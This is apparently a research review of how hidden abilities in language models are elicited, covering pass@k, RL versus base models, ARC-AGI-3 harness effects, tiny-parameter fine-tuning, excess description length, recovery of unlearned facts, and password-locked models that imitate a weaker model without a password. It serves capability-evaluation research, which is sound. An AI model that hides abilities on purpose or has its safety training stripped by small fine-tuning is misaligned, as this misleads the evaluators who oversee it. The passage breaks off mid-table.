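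Only some of these effects hide an ability. If the evaluator sets a low limit on answer length, the program cuts off a long solution before the result appears, and the model scores zero on a problem it was solving. Chat models also did worse when the researchers left out the fixed markers that normally surround each message. Both are "spurious" failures in METR's sense and are easy to fix. Variation between seeds doesn't hide an ability, because lucky and unlucky runs are draws from the same model.

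### Many attempts at the same problem

A single attempt per question can still miss a lot. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An answer that appears in 2% of single samples appears at least once in 100 samples with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

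In practice nobody knows $p$. The usual method is to draw $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ from the $n$ would contain at least one of them:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of ten answers are correct, 196 of the 252 possible sets of five answers include a correct one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^5, gives 67% when p is the observed 20%, and it underestimates pass@5 on average.

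A high pass@k is useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run tests on 100 candidate programs and keep the one that works, but 100 diagnoses don't help a patient who can't tell which is right. Guessing can also raise pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Random guessing is much less likely to produce a working program or a complete proof.

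### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely. It may teach a model to solve new problems, or make the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compares RL-trained models with the base models they came from. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models do better, but the base models catch up when both get many attempts. This suggests that the base models already had most of the ability that RL appeared to add.

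To see how such a crossing can happen, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems in one attempt. Training raises the chance to 60% on six of them, but makes the model's answers so much less varied that it never solves the other four. The average score with one attempt rises from 2% to 36%. With 100 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves about 87% of the problems and the trained model only 60%.

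In reply, Liu and colleagues trained a model with RL for much longer and on a wider range of tasks (*ProRL*, 2025). They report that it solved some problems that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. Long training could well do this, because as the model improves, it succeeds at more tasks and RL can reward those new successes. But repeated failure is weaker evidence of inability than it may seem. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail 1,000 times in a row 37% of the time.

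*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond what its base model can do, provided the training problems come in a suitable order. Order could well matter, because practice on easier problems might raise the model's chance of solving a harder one above zero, giving RL a success to reinforce.

If RL mostly makes existing ability reliable, better sampling should produce some of the same improvement. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this by sampling from base models in a way that favours complete answers with high overall probability. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, favours likely tokens one at a time.

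Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to ten equally likely answers, each with an overall probability of 0.06, while B leads to one particular answer 90% of the time, which gives that answer an overall probability of 0.36. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises the token probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, so the model starts with A 84% of the time. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power and rescaling those instead gives the answer through B a probability of 99%. Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers helps when the answers with the highest overall probability also tend to be correct.

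Karan and Du report that with their sampling method, base models scored close to RL-trained models on several single-attempt tests, and sometimes higher, but used more computation per answer. Since the weights stayed the same, the base models must already have had the capabilities that the method brought out. This doesn't show that every gain from RL comes from capabilities the base model already had.

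Reported gains from RL need to be confirmed before they are interpreted. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement when they repeated the comparison. RL clearly raised some base models' scores. One method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH500 test from 64.3% to 79.4%, though the ordinary fine-tuned version of that model scored 82.9%.

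Their comparison of pass@k before and after training gives some support to Yue and colleagues. Among the RL-trained models, DeepScaleR had the most robust gains over its starting model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its lead over that model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. S1.1-7B, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, shows the opposite pattern. Its lead over its starting model grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 10.9 with five and 13.5 with ten.

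We would expect that contrast if RL sharpens what a model already has while good demonstrations add something new, but it isn't conclusive. DeepScaleR still led by 2.2 points on AIME 2025 at ten attempts, all these figures come from tests of 30 questions, and the dispute is about far more than ten attempts. DeepScaleR's starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not a base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude only that RL caused no consistent loss of variety in the answers.

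The distinction between ability and reliability is also less clear on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. The model has gained no new ability at any single step, but a user would reasonably say that it can now do the task. Evaluators can therefore treat a base model's rare successes as a warning of what RL could make routine. Researchers have also used RL to unlock password-locked models, where they know in advance that the ability is there.

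### Tools and memory

A language model that plays a game or edits files needs a harness, which is software that controls what the model sees and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games, shows how much the harness can matter. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how few actions the player needs.

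OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes what went wrong when the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol played the benchmark's games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

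An independent test soon found an effect in the same direction, which matters because OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reporting a newer model's scores on non-public games under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

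| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, come from different effort levels. The difference is 35.9 points when both run at maximum effort and 80.5 points when both run at low effort. The adapter's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness's best run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

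The adapter easily passes the test for a reasonable prompt, which may not supply the ability itself. It contains no rules, maps or strategies for the games, and everything it carries from one turn to the next comes from observations of the game or the model's own reasoning. It therefore seems to reveal an ability rather than add one. The Standard harness appears to hinder the model by discarding its reasoning after every turn.

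Learning a game over hundreds of moves requires memory, and the weights alone don't store what happened three moves ago. It is fair to say that the ability belongs to the model and harness together, but this is also true of the Standard harness, which keeps notes and feeds them back too. No result on this benchmark comes from the weights alone, so it makes more sense to state the conditions under which a score was obtained than to look for a score that doesn't depend on any.

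Tools make it harder to tell how much of a result comes from the model. ARC Prize also let Astra play with an environment where it could run its own code. In one maze-like game, the model wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but the model wrote the useful programs itself, and the harness only ran them. If the harness had included a maze solver written by a person, a high score would have shown much less about the model.

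The size of the elicitation gap depends on which set-up counts as the default. Astra's gap is about 37 points if the default is the Standard harness. But OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so people who use those products already have the settings that produced the higher scores. The Standard harness is still useful to ARC Prize because a minimal common interface lets it compare models from different companies. For a safety evaluator who wants to know what people can do with a model, the scores with retained reasoning and compaction are more relevant.

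### What published evaluations disclose

A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the settings that produced it. The 2026 audit *Frontier Lag* checked how often researchers report these settings. It began with 112,303 records matching terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", and kept 18,574 papers that tested named language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. A language model extracted the details from each paper, and two people coded a sample to check the results.

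Of 1,044 papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 23 (2.2%) stated in the abstract whether it was on. Full texts are a fairer test because abstracts are short, but only 111 of 524 (21.2%) gave this information. Among papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether the models had access to them. Authors described their prompting strategy in 71.9% of cases, but only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the model tested.

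The tested models were often old as well. The audit compares models using an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that combines many benchmark results on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. But most papers don't give a test date, so the audit usually assumed one 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that did give a usable date, so the gap seems real but its size is uncertain.

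The audit found no statistically significant difference in strength between the models tested in papers reporting failures and those tested in papers reporting successes. Full text was available for only about a quarter of the papers, and these were not a random selection, as medicine and education were overrepresented.

The audit includes an illustration in which nine successive downgrades reduce a score on a programming benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9%. Six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three based on direct measurements each also involved switching to an older model, so the total drop is not a measured elicitation gap.

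Some papers that don't report a setting may still have used the best configuration available, and others may have tested tasks on which reasoning or tools made no difference. The audit did not rerun any experiments, so it cannot show how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation.

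## Experiments with small amounts of fine-tuning

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, it may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The amount of fine-tuning helps distinguish these cases, because a very small amount can't teach the model much.

### Training a few parameters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in a model, often billions of them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), by Elizabeth Donoway and others, asks how few would be enough. The researchers trained small numbers of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap to full fine-tuning this closed:

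$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{few}} - S_{\text{pretrained}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{pretrained}}}$$

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model's score and the fully fine-tuned model's, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For example, if the pretrained model scores 30% and the fully fine-tuned one 70%, recovering half of the gap means scoring 50%.

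A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. As an illustration, take a curve on a logarithmic scale that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000:

$$R(N) = \frac{1}{1 + (100/N)^{0.64}}$$

It gives 19% at ten parameters and 81% at 1,000. Past the halfway point, each tenfold increase in parameters adds less than the one before.

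The researchers report the same pattern across model sizes, model families and types of task, including in models trained to reason at length. Their counts are upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, since a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went lower still. They started from LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune cheaply, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices. Even the thinnest version has about three million trainable parameters in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own method, TinyLoRA, computes the correction from a short list of numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$:

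$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original matrix and describe the directions in which it already acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. Adjusting a few numbers therefore changes many weights at once, but only along directions fixed before training. The single gate parameter in the earlier illustration is similar.

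RL on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, or about one bit for every 36 of the 7,500 training problems. The update is therefore too small to have stored the answers, and it seems too small to hold much instruction in arithmetic.

The actual gain on GSM8K is probably smaller, though. A table that reuses baseline scores from earlier work lists the same untrained model at 88.2%, and lists 76.0% as the score of the smaller three-billion-parameter version. From 88.2%, training 13 parameters adds 3.6 points and full fine-tuning adds 3.5. If both baselines for the larger model are right, about 12 of the original 15 points come from a difference in prompting or scoring, and an evaluator could have gained them without any training.

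Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The table below gives average scores across GSM8K and five harder mathematics tests. The percentages in brackets are the share of the gap recovered, calculated from these averages.

| Qwen2.5 model | Untrained | About 200 parameters | About 400–500 parameters | About 100,000 parameters | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 (80%) | 46.1 (88%) | 46.9 (93%) | 48.0 |
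| 7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 (87%) | 54.4 (95%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.2 |
| 7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 (29%) | 52.8 (70%) | 55.0 (80%) | 59.5 |

Even 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the gap for 7B-Instruct. The maths-trained model needed many more, perhaps because more of its improvement was real learning or because it also had to pick up habits of answering that the other two models already had. The individual scores are noisy; one of the six tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions.

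### What a tiny update could be changing

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge needed for these problems and only the style of its answers had to change. For instance, training a few parameters may be enough to make it write longer solutions, which are known to help on mathematics. This is plausible and fits the effect of the prompt "Let's think step by step", but the experiments don't separate the effect of length from that of other changes.

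Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If so, the update may have helped it use memorised solutions rather than reason. Whether Qwen was recalling solutions or reasoning, the update drew on something already in the weights, but the difference matters to an evaluator who wants to know how the model would do on new problems.

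The training method mattered too. SFT reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for RL. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues think SFT does worse with few parameters because it trains the model to reproduce every token of a demonstration, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the right answer. In RL, only the right-or-wrong grades guide the training. The grades for four attempts at a problem carry at most four bits of information, but all of it is about whether the answers are right.

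So a failed attempt to elicit an ability by training a few parameters on demonstrations isn't strong evidence that the ability is missing. RL might bring it out in the same model, but RL needs some successes to reward, as in the dispute over RL and base models.

### Few examples and large models

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on as few as 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved only slightly or got worse.

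The smaller models work as a rough control. If 29 traces were enough to teach reasoning from scratch, they should have helped the smaller models too. It seems more likely that the traces brought out an ability the largest model already had. However, large models may learn more from each example, in which case the difference would reflect faster learning rather than a hidden ability.

Training lowered the smaller models' error in predicting held-out reasoning text. They learned to write text more like the reasoning traces without getting much better at solving the problems. A researcher who tracked only prediction error would have concluded that the training had worked.

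Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern for trained parameters, with larger models needing fewer of them to get within 5% of peak performance. They suggest that training only a handful of parameters might be enough to adapt models with trillions of parameters to many tasks. This extrapolates from much smaller models and from tests on mathematics alone. If it holds, elicitation will become easier as the abilities it can bring out become more dangerous.

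### How long a program has to be

A hundred parameters and a hundred demonstrations are both small amounts of fine-tuning, but they are hard to compare because they don't carry the same amount of information. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) convert both to bits in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

The hypothesis in their title holds that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to answer in. Critics complained that nobody had defined these terms precisely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task, at a chosen score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. They then ask how short the program can be if it may use a given model:

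$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ with model } \theta \geq \delta\}$$

The hypothesis becomes a claim that many tasks require a long program to solve from scratch but only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model.

No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so the researchers searched for short programs of three kinds. The first contains a compressed prompt, the second contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and the third contains the values of some trained parameters. Ordinary software libraries don't count towards the length. Any length they find is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist.

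The base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as 90 words of plain text, brought Olmo 3 32B, an open model, to 72.2%. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised the seven-billion-parameter Olmo's BLEU score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations.

They also ran their methods on untrained networks with random weights. The best GSM8K score they got from a random seven-billion-parameter Olmo was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained one. Most of the ability must therefore have come from pretraining, not the programs. The random network still scored 26.6% on an instruction-following test, presumably because even nonsense satisfies some formatting instructions. A score well above zero therefore need not reflect much ability.

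Raising the 32-billion-parameter model's score further, from 72.2% to 78.4%, took a much larger program of about 151 kilobytes, and the largest programs gave no substantial improvement on that. SmolLM3, with three billion parameters, levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights. Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that a few examples often don't bring a model to its peak performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. That seems right, since a model can need only a few hundred bytes to reach 72% but far more to reach 90%.

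After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits no longer raised the models' scores much on these two tests. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. On these tests, an ordinary chatbot therefore has less hidden capability left to elicit than its base model. However, the researchers acknowledge that practice may explain part of the effect, because the developers had included training data for both tests.

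A short program does not always mean the ability was there before. "Replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet" takes under 500 bits to write down, and a model that had never seen the cipher could learn it from that. A small number of bits is evidence of elicitation only when the task would need many bits without the model. Nobody can measure that second number well. It is obviously large for school mathematics in plain English, since a program would have to understand the language first, but it may be tiny for a narrow trick.

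### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues proposed *excess description length* (EDL) in January 2026. Unlike program length, which counts everything that has to be supplied, EDL is meant to count only the part that made the model better at predicting new examples.

They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of training questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the model she gets by training on the questions and answers. She sends him the answers one by one instead of sending billions of weights. Sending each answer takes as many bits as the current model's loss on it. After each answer, both make the same update to their copies, so the next answer usually takes fewer bits.

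The total she sends is the sum of the model's losses on its first pass through the data, with each loss taken just before the update on that example. Some of those bits would be necessary even with the finished model, because no model predicts every answer perfectly. Subtracting them leaves the EDL:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model has trained on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on separate test examples. Later passes through the same data matter only if they lower $L_{\text{final}}$, since Bob already has the answers and Alice sends nothing more.

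Suppose four examples have losses of 3.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits per example. The losses add up to 4.6 bits, and the finished model would still need 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 bits for the same examples, so the EDL is 2.6 bits. The first example accounts for 2.5 of those bits, as we would expect if the model already had the ability and needed only to find out what the task was.

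Suppose a second model trains on 1,000 examples, and its losses fall evenly from 3.0 to 0.5 bits. The losses average 1.75 bits and total about 1,750. The finished model would still need 500 bits to encode the examples, so the EDL is about 1,250 bits. Both models end with the same test loss, but the second took in almost 500 times as much information to reach it.

### Eliciting and teaching as the data grows

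Donoway and colleagues put more weight on how EDL changes with the size of the training set than on any single total. To see why, suppose in the two illustrations that the first model stops learning after four examples and the second after 1,000. With only 100 examples, the second model's loss falls only to 2.75.

| Training examples | Elicited: total EDL | Elicited: per example | Taught: total EDL | Taught: per example |
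|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 bits | 0.026 | 13 bits | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 bits | 0.0026 | 1,250 bits | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 bits | 0.00026 | 1,250 bits | 0.13 |

As the amount of training data grows, EDL per example only falls for the elicited ability, but rises and then falls for the taught one. A single measurement of 0.13 bits per example could come from either end of the taught ability's curve, so an evaluator has to repeat the training with several amounts of data.

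The rise happens because early examples of a new subject don't help much with the test. Donoway and colleagues model a task as $K$ separate concepts, each of which the model learns the first time it sees an example of it, saving $\Delta$ bits on later questions about that concept. Write $r$ for the average number of examples per concept, which is $n$ divided by $K$. With examples drawn at random, the expected EDL per example is approximately

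$$\Delta \cdot \frac{e^{r} - 1 - r}{r\,e^{r}}.$$

With 100 concepts worth 2 bits each, ten examples give about 0.09 bits per example. This figure peaks at about 0.60 after 179 examples, when the examples have covered 83% of the concepts, and falls to 0.20 by 1,000 examples. A real model doesn't learn a concept completely in one go, and the researchers use these numbers to illustrate the rise and fall rather than to describe real training.

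They also use random labels to check that EDL doesn't count memorisation as an ability that carries over to new questions. If each answer is chosen at random from four options, the best possible loss is 2 bits per answer. Alice needs 2,000 bits to send 1,000 such answers, and the finished model would need 2,000 bits for another 1,000. The EDL is therefore zero, even if the model has memorised every answer it saw.

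### What else moves the number

EDL depends on both what the model had already learned and how the researcher trains it. In the four-example case, a lower learning rate might give first-pass losses of 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7. If further passes still bring the test loss down to 0.5, the EDL is 11.4 − 2.0 = 9.4 bits, even though the model and the data are the same.

Batching has a similar effect, because training software usually scores several examples before making one update. If it puts all four examples in one batch, and the untrained model's loss on each is 3.0 bits, the EDL becomes 12 − 2 = 10 bits. A model therefore has no single EDL for a task, and an evaluator can compare EDL between two models only if the training procedure is the same. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as informative, because some procedures extract more from the same data.

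The order of the examples has a smaller effect. An ambiguous example takes more bits to encode if it comes before a clear one, so the total varies somewhat between shuffles of the same data. Averaging over several shuffles deals with this. Training for too long is a more serious problem because it can raise the test loss and even make the EDL negative.

The format of the answers can also distort EDL. If every answer has to begin "The answer is", the model learns the phrase from the first few examples, and the loss falls quickly whether or not the model can do the task. When fine-tuning is teaching a new ability, this can make EDL per example fall at first, so that early teaching looks like elicitation. If the model already has the ability, learning the phrase adds bits unrelated to it. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer's own tokens, or teaching the format beforehand.

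Even a clean EDL measurement only measures prediction. In the experiment with 29 reasoning traces, the smaller models got better at predicting such text with little or no gain in reasoning, yet EDL computed on that text would probably be positive. EDL also applies only to supervised fine-tuning so far, not to RL, which needed the fewest parameters in Morris and colleagues' experiments.

### Tests where the researchers know what the model knew

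To show that the pattern distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching it, researchers need cases where they already know which is happening. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports such experiments, along with measurements on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits of information from a single example were enough to reach a large share of the best performance.

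Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments that accompany their theory, run on Llama 3 models (one to eight billion parameters), Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B (one billion). In the most useful of these, the researchers first taught a model a skill in one form, such as multiplication written with operator signs, and then measured EDL on a related task. The first round of training cut the information needed for the related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and what had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell almost to zero, as the theory predicts.

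This is better evidence than a comparison of easy and hard tasks, in which the researcher has to guess what pretraining taught, because here only the earlier training changed. But a skill learned in a recent, deliberate round of training may be easier to bring out than one picked up from scattered web pages, so the same factor may not apply to both.

The companion experiments also link EDL to the number of trained parameters. An adapter, a small set of added parameters, performs worse than full fine-tuning when it has to hold too much information. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when the task elicited an ability the model already had (100 to 1,000 bits for an adapter with 10,000 parameters), and at more than one bit per parameter when the task taught a new ability (more than 10,000 bits for the same adapter). Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical reason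 for these thresholds is still an open question.

Most practical training sets will fall between the two cases. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) distinguish biomedical facts that a model has in its weights but doesn't reliably produce under greedy decoding from facts that its weights scarcely represent. Training on a mixture would elicit the first kind and teach the second, and a single EDL figure for the whole set wouldn't show how many there were of each.

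### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

If a little training can bring out an ability, training a model not to show it may not remove it. Jain and colleagues tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They used small networks and artificial tasks, such as counting symbols in a string, so that they knew which abilities each network had before fine-tuning.

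The researchers fine-tuned these networks on other tasks until an ability seemed to be gone, then looked for it using probes and pruning (removing parts of the network). In most cases the ability was still there. Fine-tuning had added what they call a "wrapper", a minimal change on top of the old ability that altered the output. When they retrained a network on a task where the old ability was useful, it came back after only a few training steps.

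The ability's quick return is convincing evidence that it was still there, because learning it from scratch takes far longer. The speed is also a practical worry, since a developer might accidentally remove a safety wrapper while training the model for an unrelated product. These experiments used toy networks, though, and large models trained for longer might change more deeply.

### Recovering facts that unlearning was meant to remove

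"Unlearning" methods are meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Training the model on the deleted facts and seeing how quickly it gets them right is a poor test of these methods, because the training itself supplies the facts and any model could learn them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem. They split the facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other. They apply an unlearning method to both groups, fine-tune the model on the first, and test it on the second. A model that had lost the information would do no better on the second group after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning data doesn't contain those answers.

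Fine-tuning on the first group recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had on the held-out facts before unlearning. Guessing would account for some of this accuracy in a multiple-choice test. If a model originally got 60% right with four options per question, recovering 88% of that would bring it to about 53%, compared with 25% from guessing. The recovered score would still be far above what the training could have supplied, so most of the information must have stayed in the weights.

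This is stronger evidence than counting bits or parameters in one respect: the training data doesn't contain the tested facts at all, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide how much information is too little to teach an ability. The method works best for isolated facts. With a skill such as programming, practice on one problem helps with others, so training problems can't be cleanly separated from test problems.

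Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when researchers try to remove facts they taught the model by fine-tuning. Facts from pretraining may be harder to remove. A developer who tests an unlearning method only on fine-tuned facts could therefore overrate it, and the same concern applies to any experiment that teaches a model an ability before trying to hide it.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

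Instead of removing knowledge from a trained model, developers can keep it out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

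Filtered and unlearned models both score badly at first, and enough training will defeat either method, but filtering takes far more. For an attacker, 300 million tokens of specialised text is a serious obstacle in a way that a few known facts are not. We would also expect this difference if fine-tuning an unlearned model mostly elicits knowledge, whereas fine-tuning a filtered model has to teach it.

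The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Such a prompt would not count as reasonable under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, because it supplies what the model lacks, but someone with a search engine and the right documents could still write it.

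## Password-locked models and what unlocks them

When fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score, nobody knows for certain what the model could do beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues note that researchers know of only a few natural cases where testers failed to bring out an ability a model had. These cases are a biased sample because each failure was recognised only after someone found the right prompt or training data, so abilities that are harder to find are still missing.

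A password-locked model is a capable model trained to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Its score with the password measures the hidden ability, while leaving the password out gives the score an ordinary test would give. The makers hid the ability deliberately, so they know it is there. If an elicitation method that doesn't use the password fails to raise the lower score, the method is at fault.

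### A first attempt with small models

Fabien Roger, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried the idea in 2023 on four models with between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. One task was to add together as many as ten one-digit numbers. The models learned to always answer correctly when there were six numbers or fewer. For longer sums, they learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the password, a sentence about watching a film, and otherwise to leave out every number after the sixth. Such a model would answer 21 instead of 36 if asked for 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 without the password.

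Roger then tried to unlock the models without the password. He fine-tuned them on correct answers to the short sums and ran RL on sums of every length. Accuracy on the long sums barely rose in any of the four models. The two smaller models still did much better with the password than without it, so RL had failed to bring out an ability they still had. The two larger ones lost abilities during training, which makes their results harder to interpret. Roger thought that longer or more skilfully run RL might have solved this particular task.

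The fine-tuning on short sums probably had little effect on the lock because the models already answered those sums correctly. Roger expected fine-tuning on demonstrations of the hard problems themselves to remove a lock very quickly, and his preliminary results with a few good samples supported this.

A second task was to write product reviews with as many stars as possible. RL succeeded easily, and the models often ended up writing little more than "excellent product". But RL also succeeded with a model trained without a password, only on reviews of three stars or fewer. Any model could find a high-scoring answer to this task by chance, so success on it was not evidence of hidden abilities.

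### How to build a lock

Greenblatt, Roger and two other researchers used larger models and more realistic tasks in 2024. Their training set has two parts:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ w(x))\} \cup \{(k\,x\,k,\ s(x))\}, \qquad x \in \mathcal{D}$$

Here $x$ is a problem from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $k$ is the password, and each pair consists of a prompt and the answer the model learns to give. In the first part, the answer $w(x)$ comes from a weak model. In the second part, the password appears before and after the problem, and the answer $s(x)$ comes from a strong model. Both parts draw problems from the same collection, so only the password determines which kind of answer the model should give.

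The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers put a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples to keep the model from learning a cruder rule, such as answering well whenever any extra sentence surrounds the problem. The wrong passwords included "Swordfish are the best fish", the opening moves of a chess game, and strings of random characters.

They built locked models for four main tasks. The weak answers came from Pythia models, a family of small open models.

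| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Source of weak answers | Source of strong answers | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | DeepSeek-Math itself | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | DeepSeek-Coder after SFT and RL | Reference critiques by GPT-4 |
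| MMLU (multiple choice) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The answer key | The answer key |

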